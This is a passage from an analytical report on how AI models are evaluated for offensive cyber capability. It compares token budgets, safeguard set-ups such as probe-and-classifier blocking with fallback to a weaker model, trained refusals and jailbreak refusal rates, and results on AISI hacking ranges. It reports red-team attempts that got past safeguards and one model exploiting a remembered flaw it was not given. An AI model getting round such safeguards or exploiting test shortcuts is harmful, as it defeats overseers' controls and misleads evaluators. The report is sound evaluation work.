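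- **Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4:** 10 runs each, up to 100 million tokens.
- **GPT-5.3-Codex:** 10 runs up to 10 million tokens, and 5 up to 100 million.
- **Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5:** 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, and 5 up to 100 million.
- **Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o:** 10 runs each, up to 10 million tokens only.

The bend in some of the curves at 10 million tokens may therefore only reflect the smaller number of runs beyond that point. Testers never gave the two oldest models the large budget, so the results don't show whether those models would catch up with enough tokens, as the inference-budget explanation predicts.

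Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, got the large budget but didn't catch up. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still progressing at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. One extra step in any of a model's five runs would have put *g* above 1, so neither model can have completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

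AISI found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI reports that under the same limit, that version finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version with the same product name finished it in 6 of 10. The difference could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Better evidence that the later version improved is that it also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

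Results on the range may also overstate how useful large budgets are to real attackers. The range doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, so the model can try one approach after another until something works. On a monitored network, each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### What a success costs

These runs are cheap by the standards of professional hacking. With its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI puts the average cost of a CTF run at around $10 and the highest at under $60. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on the easier tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a maximum cost of about $80 per attempt.

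Because the price of a result matters more than the price of a run, Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high for small budgets, where almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that would fail anyway.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, provide data for working this out on Cybench. They ran each model three times on 39 of its challenges, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per run. They then replayed the records and counted a run as a failure if it had spent more than $0.80. This is the same method as the cumulative curve, with dollars in place of tokens. The agents didn't know their budgets, so they probably wouldn't have behaved differently under the lower limit.

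| Model | Score at $0.80 | Full score | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |

A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained nothing, but its original limit was only $0.75, so the higher cap in the replay couldn't make a difference.

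DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, had 89 successes at the lower limit for a total of $30.43, or $0.34 each. At the full limit it had 101 for $48.88, or $0.48 each. The last 12 successes therefore cost about $1.54 apiece, more than four times as much as the earlier ones. (The paper's own cost-per-solve figures are three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the successes in an average round.)

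To measure capability without overspending, AISI recommends finding the budget at which cost per success is lowest. V4 Flash's successes were cheaper at $0.80, but its score was higher at $2.10. An attacker with thousands of possible targets would care about the lowest cost per success, while one who needs to break into a particular company would care about the highest success rate. The highest success rate is also more relevant to comparing the explanations here.

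V4 Flash is also the best example here of a larger budget partly making up for weaker skill. It averaged 145 tool calls per run, against 21 for GPT-5.5, and Kassianik and colleagues found that it was still solving challenges after more than 800 calls. It scored well above Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 scored higher at $0.80 than either V4 Flash or Opus 4.8 did at $2.10.

A dollar limit doesn't set a fixed token limit, because $0.80 buys far more tokens from a cheap model than from an expensive one. Refusals had little effect on these three models. Opus 4.8 refused in 5 of 117 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and V4 Flash in none.

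The same researchers also tested defensive work, in which a model uses a company's logs to investigate a past attack. Doubling V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. More tokens evidently help much less when the model has to notice the right piece of evidence than when it can keep trying exploits.

### Five times the tokens, in months of progress

The Lyptus study's results can be used to express the effect of a larger token budget in months of progress. The study used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals provided the human comparison. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

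The number of doublings between the two horizons is

> log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 1.76

Lyptus found that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the 1.76 doublings that one model gained from five times as many tokens equal about 10 months of new releases. A chart that compared an old model at 2 million tokens with a new one at 10 million would overstate progress by about that much.

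That estimate is probably too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, says that the researchers reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second try at each of those tasks as well as more tokens, while its earlier successes counted without being rerun.

A second try can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. The invented model from the time-horizon section solves half of all 80-minute tasks and 29 percent of tasks that take about 190 minutes. With two independent tries at one of the longer tasks, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.71², or about 50 percent. The second try therefore raises its 50 percent horizon from 80 to about 190 minutes, or 1.27 doublings, without any increase in the token limit.

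If GPT-5.3 Codex behaved like this, only about 0.5 of its 1.76 doublings would come from the extra tokens, equivalent to roughly three months of progress. But real tries aren't independent. A model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will usually fail again, so a second try adds little. The extra tokens probably account for between three and ten months of progress, and a full rerun at 10 million tokens, including the tasks the model had already solved, would narrow that range.

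The study is also not fully independent of earlier work. Peters, who had already estimated a doubling time of about five months in 2025, writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that his grant funding led to the formation of Lyptus, a not-for-profit group in Australia. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than if they came from unconnected groups.

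### How far budget and generation interact

On hard tasks, newer models benefit more from additional tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each tenfold increase in tokens added once a model had begun to solve CTF tasks. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.944, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the correlation was only 0.2.

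The 0.944 is a little less impressive than it looks, because it largely reflects the same improvement as the correlation between release date and final score, which is also 0.944. A model that scores higher after the same number of tokens will usually have a steeper curve.

AISI found that the time-horizon trend is 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which gives a rough idea of how much more newer models gain from a larger budget. At the smaller budget, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year. If "60 percent steeper" means 60 percent more doublings per month, it grows 17-fold at the larger budget. The twentyfold increase in tokens then lengthens a new model's horizon by a factor nearly three times as large as for a model a year older.

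When a strong model has few tasks left to solve, its advantage in gaining from a larger token budget can disappear or reverse. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 gained the least from the higher limit because it had already solved nearly everything at the lower one. Larger budgets still help the best models on AISI's harder tasks, which a tester who used only Cybench might miss.

These results suggest that each generation raises the limit of what a model can do, and that a large inference budget is increasingly necessary to reach it. Neither inference budget nor training compute explains nearly all of the results. Sonnet 4.5 stopped advancing on The Last Ones despite larger budgets, and o3 remained well behind Mythos Preview on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens, but larger budgets still added 19 points to Opus 4.8's score on Cybench. These experiments can't show which part of a new generation's training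 raises the limit.

Comparisons over time can mix the effects of newer models and larger token budgets. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeds at them 73 percent of the time. Mythos Preview had up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's chart for the easier tasks shows that models up to Claude 4 Opus had a limit of 2.5 million, and if the same limit applied to the expert tasks, part of the rise comes from the larger budget. Other testers often disclose less than AISI does. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 didn't give a token limit.

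## Fable and Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber: one model under different safeguards

Researchers can isolate the effect of the token budget by running one model with several budgets. To do the same for guardrails, they need to run one model with its safeguards on and then off, on the same tasks and with the same budget. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began to offer their strongest models in a restricted and a more permissive version, and comparing the two versions comes close to that experiment.

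### Which versions share their weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable 5 is the public version. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with fewer safeguards in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that those two models also have identical weights.

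Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. It escalates anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the decision to block the conversation depends on both verdicts. If the conversation is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model, answers instead of Fable on most interfaces.

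*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards. Vetted defenders can get GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which has classifiers that block fewer requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. The first two seem to be the same model with different classifiers, though OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the weights are the same.

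GPT-5.5-Cyber had further training, so its weights differ from GPT-5.5's, and comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards. OpenAI describes the May 2026 preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive" on security tasks and says it didn't intend to make the model significantly more capable.

OpenAI's examples suggest why looser classifiers weren't enough. When a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw, either a classifier flags the chat or the default GPT-5.5 itself declines and offers defensive help instead. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but won't test it on a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber does both. GPT-5.5's refusal to run the test seems to come from the model itself, so loosening a classifier wouldn't remove it.

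### The missing half of the comparison

Anthropic's two system cards and OpenAI's post on access don't report a model's score on the same cyber benchmark both with and without safeguards. Anthropic ran its cyber benchmarks on Mythos with the safeguards off. It reported no scores for Fable because, it says, Fable's classifiers fire consistently on all of these tests, which leaves Fable's performance "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's.

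The published results come from five benchmarks, four of which appear in the table below:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A model can capture up to 16 flags per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own. It has 300 turns. The figures below for Mythos 5 and 5.1 come from runs in which the test software urged the model to continue if it stopped early.
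- **OSS-Fuzz** gives a model about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it.
- **CyberGym** asks a model to reproduce known flaws, with one attempt at each.
- **Firefox 147** starts from known crashes in Mozilla's browser and counts working exploits over 250 attempts.

Anthropic states no token or turn limit for the last three. It reports the fifth benchmark, ExploitGym, only in the later system card. Mythos 5.1 produced more working exploits on ExploitGym than Mythos 5 did, with limits of two and six hours per task.

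| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top grade | 0 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| CyberGym | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% | not reported |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

ExploitBench is the only one of these tests for which Anthropic also reports how often Fable 5's classifiers fired. They flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3 percent, after 27 turns on average. This allows a rough estimate of the missing score. If Opus 4.8 performs as usual in the flagged runs, and Mythos 5 performs as usual in the other three, Fable 5 captures

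> (407 × 5.56 + 3 × 10.75) / 410 = 5.6 flags

per run, about half of what the same weights achieve without safeguards. On an interface that blocks flagged requests without passing them to Opus 4.8, the average would drop below 0.1, apart from any flags captured before the block. What Fable 5 users can do therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic does after a flag.

The estimate of 5.6 could be too low, because the stronger model works for 27 turns before the average flag, and Opus 4.8 may get further from a half-finished exploit than from scratch. It could also be too high, because Opus 4.8 normally runs with cyber safeguards, and Anthropic measured its 5.56 flags with those switched off.

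Anthropic gives no flag rate for the other tests, so outsiders can't estimate even roughly how much of Mythos 5's skill on them reaches a Fable 5 user. It's also impossible to tell how many of the blocked runs would have failed anyway.

AISI's work on these models has the same gap. It tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for skill and the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards for resistance to attack, but didn't report scores for both models on the same tasks. In the findings Anthropic published, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It didn't finish Cooling Tower or Doing Life, a new range similar to The Last Ones but with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences. No model had got past step 21 of 23 on Doing Life. AISI's statement gives neither token limits nor refusal rates.

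OpenAI has published one pair of scores, but the two models differ in training as well as safeguards. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which replaced the preview in June 2026, scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, against 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the company calls the new version "more permissive and more capable".

Fewer refusals could explain the whole 3.8-point gain. If GPT-5.5 refused 4.4 percent of the tasks, and those tasks were about as hard for it as the others, it would have scored 85.6 percent without refusals. That rate is plausible, since GPT-5.5 refused 7 of 117 runs (6 percent) in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test. But OpenAI may have lowered refusals for its own CyberGym run, in which case the gain would mostly reflect greater skill. A CyberGym score for the May preview would help settle the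 question, because OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less.

### What "safeguards disabled" covers

Testers who report a score with "safeguards disabled" have usually switched off only the classifiers, leaving any trained refusals in place. In the July 2026 AISI tests in which agents got into GitHub, for example, the classifiers were off, but the models weren't helpful-only variants and could still have refused some tasks.

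Anthropic's cyber scores have the same limitation. The September system card distinguishes a helpful-only version from the final snapshot and says that evaluations use the final snapshot unless stated otherwise. The cyber section mentions a helpful-only model only as the automated attacker used to test the safeguards, and gives no score for that model's hacking skill.

| Set-up | Classifiers | Trained refusals |
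|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1, public versions | On | Present |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Loosened | Apparently present |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not specified | Reduced by further training |
| Mythos 5 and 5.1 in Anthropic's cyber tests | Off | Present |
| AISI's July 2026 tests | Off | Could remain |
| Helpful-only model | Off | Absent or much reduced |

The same product name can cover different safeguard settings. Customers with access to Mythos 5.1 get relaxed safeguards in certain fields, while Anthropic's testers used it with the safeguards off.

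Trained refusals can hide a capability almost completely. Anthropic uses helpful-only variants to test whether its models can run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media. The helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 completed 67.1 percent of the steps in a scenario about discouraging voters and 46.8 percent in one about stirring up social divisions. The fully trained version refused essentially from the first turn with no classifier involved, so testing it alone would have shown almost no capability.

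### How often the models still refuse

Mythos 5 also refuses many hacking requests without the extra safeguards. Anthropic tested this in Claude Code, its coding tool, using 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 benign or dual-use (useful for both attack and defence) requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
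|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |

In the September card, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and completed 98.4 percent of the other requests. Under updated grading, Mythos 5 scored 90.7 and 99.0 percent, so the two models' results are nearly the same.

How much leftover refusals lower a score depends on which kind of request the test resembles. Suppose a model could solve 80 percent of the tasks in a test. If it refuses 0.4 percent of the tasks, its score falls by 0.3 points. If it refuses 90 percent, its score falls by 72 points, to 8 percent.

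Mythos 5 clearly doesn't treat exploit benchmarks like malicious requests. It produced working exploits in 88.4 percent of the Firefox attempts, which would have been at most 10 percent if it had refused 90 percent of them. On CyberGym, it caused some crash in the target program in 99.4 percent of tasks, so it refused at most 0.6 percent outright, or about nine tasks. It could still have stopped deliberately after a first crash, but Anthropic doesn't report any such cases.

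The limit is much looser for OSS-Fuzz, where Mythos 5 got no crash from 20 percent of the targets. Most of those failures are probably due to the difficulty of finding the flaw without any hints, but the published scores can't confirm this.

Refusal rates from one set of prompts may not apply to another, because refusals depend on the wording of a request as well as its content. Benchmark prompts usually present a task as an authorised exercise, which probably keeps refusals low.

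If the remaining refusals in AISI's time-horizon tests were as rare as Mythos 5's on dual-use requests, they would have little effect on the measured horizons too. For the hypothetical model in the time-horizon section, which has an 80 percent horizon of 20 minutes, refusing 0.4 percent of tasks would shorten the horizon by about 2 percent. Refusing 1.6 percent, the highest rate consistent with Mythos 5.1's results, would shorten it by about 8 percent. Both effects are small compared with a horizon that doubles every few months. Older models may have refused more, though, and these figures don't cover them.

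### Offensive capability with the classifiers off

On Firefox 147, Opus 4.8 produced working exploits in 8.8 percent of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4 percent. If guardrails explained this gap, the two models would score alike once nothing blocked either of them. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, which earns half marks, but rarely turned this into a full exploit. A model that gets that far hasn't refused the task, so its failures look like a lack of skill.

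The same test gives a firmer figure for Claude Opus 5, a later model, which earned at least half marks in 87.2 percent of attempts and produced working exploits in 52.4 percent. Even if every attempt that earned nothing was a refusal that would otherwise have succeeded, its exploit rate would rise only to 65.2 percent, 23 points below Mythos 5 and 33 below Mythos 5.1.

Fewer refusals could explain more of the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Mythos Preview failed to complete 8.9 percent of the dual-use and benign requests, compared with 0.4 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals would explain the small gains on CyberGym and in OSS-Fuzz crashes if Mythos Preview had refused just 1 to 4 percent of the tasks. AISI also found the two models about equally capable.

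Fewer refusals can't explain all of the 17.6-point gain on Firefox. If Mythos Preview refused 8.9 percent of those attempts, its score without refusals would be between 78 and 80 percent, so fewer refusals would account for at most 7 to 9 points. The true contribution is probably smaller, because Mythos Preview caused a crash in 97.1 percent of CyberGym tasks and so refused at most 2.9 percent of them outright.

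Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 is a better test because the two models refuse at nearly the same rates. With the same limit of 300 turns, Mythos 5.1 captured 12.61 flags on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 captured 10.75. Refusals could explain this gap only if Mythos 5 had refused about 15 percent more of the runs than Mythos 5.1, and nothing in the Claude Code results suggests such a difference.

The OSS-Fuzz results also suggest that Mythos 5.1 did not improve by refusing less. Fewer refusals should have led to crashes on more targets, but it crashed slightly fewer, 78.7 percent against 80.0, while earning the top grade on 17 targets instead of 13. Four extra targets out of about 830 could be luck, but together with the ExploitBench result they suggest that Mythos 5.1 became better at the difficult final stages of an exploit.

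Guardrails therefore don't explain the gap in offensive capability between Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, or the improvement from Mythos 5 to 5.1. They may explain part of the much smaller improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining gains come from more training compute, better methods or more training on hacking tasks, since Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it used for any of these models.

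### What users can get

The guardrail explanation is largely right about the capability available to users. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which wrote working Firefox exploits in 88.4 percent of attempts. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 subscribers got roughly the capability of Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8 percent on the same test and might score lower with its own safeguards on. Training can't explain that difference, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model.

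Anthropic has one set of results with safeguards on, from a test in which an automated attacker tried to get past them and have each model complete short hacking tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Available capability on these tasks fell with each release, even though Fable 5 runs on by far the most capable weights of the three.

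The 5 percent figure seems to conflict with the claim that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which allowed 57 percent. This is probably because the test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. An attacker could use Opus 4.8 directly, so the 5 percent is a better measure of what Fable 5 adds than of everything available to the public.

The weights improved again with Fable 5.1, but flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8. Public users therefore gained little or nothing on exploit tasks, even though the new model could write Firefox exploits in 98 percent of attempts. If Anthropic removed the classifiers, the capability available to the public would jump without further training, and anyone who tracked only the public product would probably mistake this for an improvement in the model itself.

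Anthropic has already loosened one safeguard by letting Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities. They still cannot search compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Linder and colleagues' experts draw a related distinction. They rate scanning a private codebase for common flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, and writing exploits for those flaws as a meaningful one. Fable 5.1 users may now get the stronger model's skill rather than Opus 4.8's when they search source code, so Anthropic's "nearly identical" is too sweeping for this kind of work.

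Fable 5.1's safeguards also interrupt less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic reports that in a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, 60 percent of Fable 5's runs fell back to another model, compared with 23 percent of Fable 5.1's. The gap shows how much safeguards can differ within the same product line, though these figures aren't refusal rates for hacking tasks.

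How much capability a user can get also depends on how hard they try. AISI's specialists got Fable 5 to answer single offensive questions within hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI described these as interim results from a compressed testing period. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. On this evidence, a determined expert can get somewhat more from Fable than an ordinary subscriber can, but still far less than a vetted user can get from Mythos.

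## GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: stricter refusals and higher capability

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so comparing them shows the effect of safeguards. OpenAI's move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provides a different test of whether guardrails explain the rise in cyber capability. Astra refuses more hacking requests than Sol but scored much higher on tests of hacking skill.

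### How much stricter Astra's refusals are

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusal training. OpenAI ran these tests without its classifiers, so they measure only the refusals trained into the weights.

The gap in refusal rates probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which put Sol at a disadvantage. The 95 percent intervals run from 54 to 64 percent for Sol and from 88 to 94 percent for Astra, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused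 83 percent of those.

The 91.5 percent figure comes from jailbreak prompts, which are unusual, so it doesn't measure how often Astra refuses ordinary security tasks. OpenAI measured that more directly by counting how many ordinary tasks each model completes, first with default access and then with Daybreak Blue, its access level for vetted defenders.

| Task | Sol, default | Astra, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
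|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised simulated attacks) | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

Default users could already get so little offensive cyber work done with Sol that Astra's stricter refusals could make almost no difference. The public launch version of Astra handles defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra is also limited at the Daybreak Blue access level, where it fully completed only 3.5 percent of advanced cyber requests in a separate test.

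OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter refusal policy, under which it declines most dual-use work. OpenAI can switch this policy on for accounts that look risky. This makes refusal training harder to distinguish from system-level safeguards, because OpenAI can now tighten some of the trained refusals for one customer without retraining the model.

### The Zero Energy range

The clearest comparison of the models' skill comes from Zero Energy, a hardened network that AISI spent five months building with SpecterOps, a US security company. AISI tested Sol, Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on it with their cyber safeguards off, and published the results on 1 December 2026.

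Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. A model succeeds if it recovers a credential that gives it administrative control of the research area.

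AISI deliberately planted no route to that goal, unlike in The Last Ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either. The models had the objective but no hints or internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
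| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

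### How firm Sol's zero is

Help Net Security reports that Sol failed every time but doesn't say how many attempts it had or how many tokens it could use, and both affect how much we can conclude from its failures.

The number of runs matters less than one might expect. If a model solves none of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is

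> 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives an upper limit of 63 percent for three runs and 22 percent for twelve. By the same reasoning, 11 successes in 11 runs put GPT-6 Astra's success rate at 76 percent or more. So even three failed runs would show that Sol was less likely to succeed under the test conditions.

The token budget is a bigger problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token, its median run used nearly 190 million. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would then have stopped a typical GPT-6 Astra run before it finished.

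Sol would probably need more tokens than Astra. Irregular, which tested both models, estimated that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's at the same price per token. If that ratio applied to Zero Energy, Sol would need about 560 million tokens, worth about $1,300, for each success. This is a rough guess, but Sol could have failed every run because its token budget was too small. AISI could settle this by publishing Sol's token limit and showing whether Sol was still making progress when its runs ended.

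### What the range leaves out

A mistake in the range gave the models more access than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying the models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the Astra models can do once they have a foothold, but is little evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the range.

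The error has less effect on the comparison between models. The fault was in the network's router, so Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. The error could still exaggerate the overall gap between them if Sol would have handled the skipped stage as well as Astra.

As in The Last Ones, no security team was watching the network, so being noisy did little to hurt the models' chances. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and Sol 51 percent, so Astra barely improved at the skill that Zero Energy tested least.

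The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software was last patched before September. A newer model might know about flaws published since then, which would improve its chances without making it a better hacker in general. However, AISI's description of original research suggests that the models weren't just looking up known flaws.

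Some of the omissions make the task easier than a real attack, but Haigh thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, and better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The absolute level of danger is therefore hard to judge, but the comparison with Sol is more reliable because all three models faced the same kind of network with their safeguards off.

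### GPT-6.2 Astra's lower cost per solve

Both Astra models solved every completed run, so cost per success is a more useful comparison than success rate. Because no completed run failed, cost per success equals the average cost of a run, and the published medians are close enough to that average for this comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range for 61 percent less than GPT-6 Astra, and in a little over a third of the time. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

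AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Diario TI reports that the costs are based on public API prices, so a lower price per token could explain some of the saving. Help Net Security gives a token count only for GPT-6.2 Astra. Running time is no better than cost as a measure of skill, because it also depends on how fast OpenAI's servers produce tokens.

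A larger inference budget can't explain the improvement, because the newer model cost less. Looser guardrails on the public product don't explain it either. According to the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI told the press that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the version AISI tested and that access to its cyber functions requires separate vetting.

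### OpenAI's exploit tests

OpenAI's own tests cover a narrower skill, turning a software flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI doubts this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Memory of old vulnerabilities may have raised its score on other tasks. The 100 percent also can't be compared with Anthropic's results for the Mythos models, because Anthropic averages over individual runs, while OpenAI gives a model full marks for a flaw if it takes full control in any of five attempts.

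To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control much more often than Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version and treats the drop from 100 percent as a measure of how much the old benchmark overstated Astra's ability.

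Much of that drop may come from the scoring. If 39 percent is the success rate of a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

> 1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. But a model could still score close to 100 percent on one measure and 39 percent on the other without memorising anything.

The comparison on the new flaws has a more serious problem. OpenAI says Astra's results reflect Daybreak Blue access but doesn't say what access Sol had. Sol completes 5 percent of exploit-writing tasks by default and 90 percent with Daybreak Blue, so a mismatch in access could produce a very large gap by itself. OpenAI presumably gave both models similar access.

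Android Central reports that Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the challenges are solvable. If that estimate still holds for the version OpenAI used, Astra solved between 61 and 71 percent of the solvable ones. OpenAI says that Astra has a higher success rate than Sol and uses tokens more efficiently, with the largest advantage on shorter solutions.

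The models are unlikely to have seen the answers to two other tests. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a compiled program functions without its source code, using 19 programs written privately for the test. With four tries at each of the 262 tasks, Astra solved 99.2 percent and Sol 68.7 percent. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets similar to those that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and Sol into one.

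### The Critical designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models' cyber skill and sets the safeguards each level requires. Sol and earlier models had reached at most the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold.

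A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
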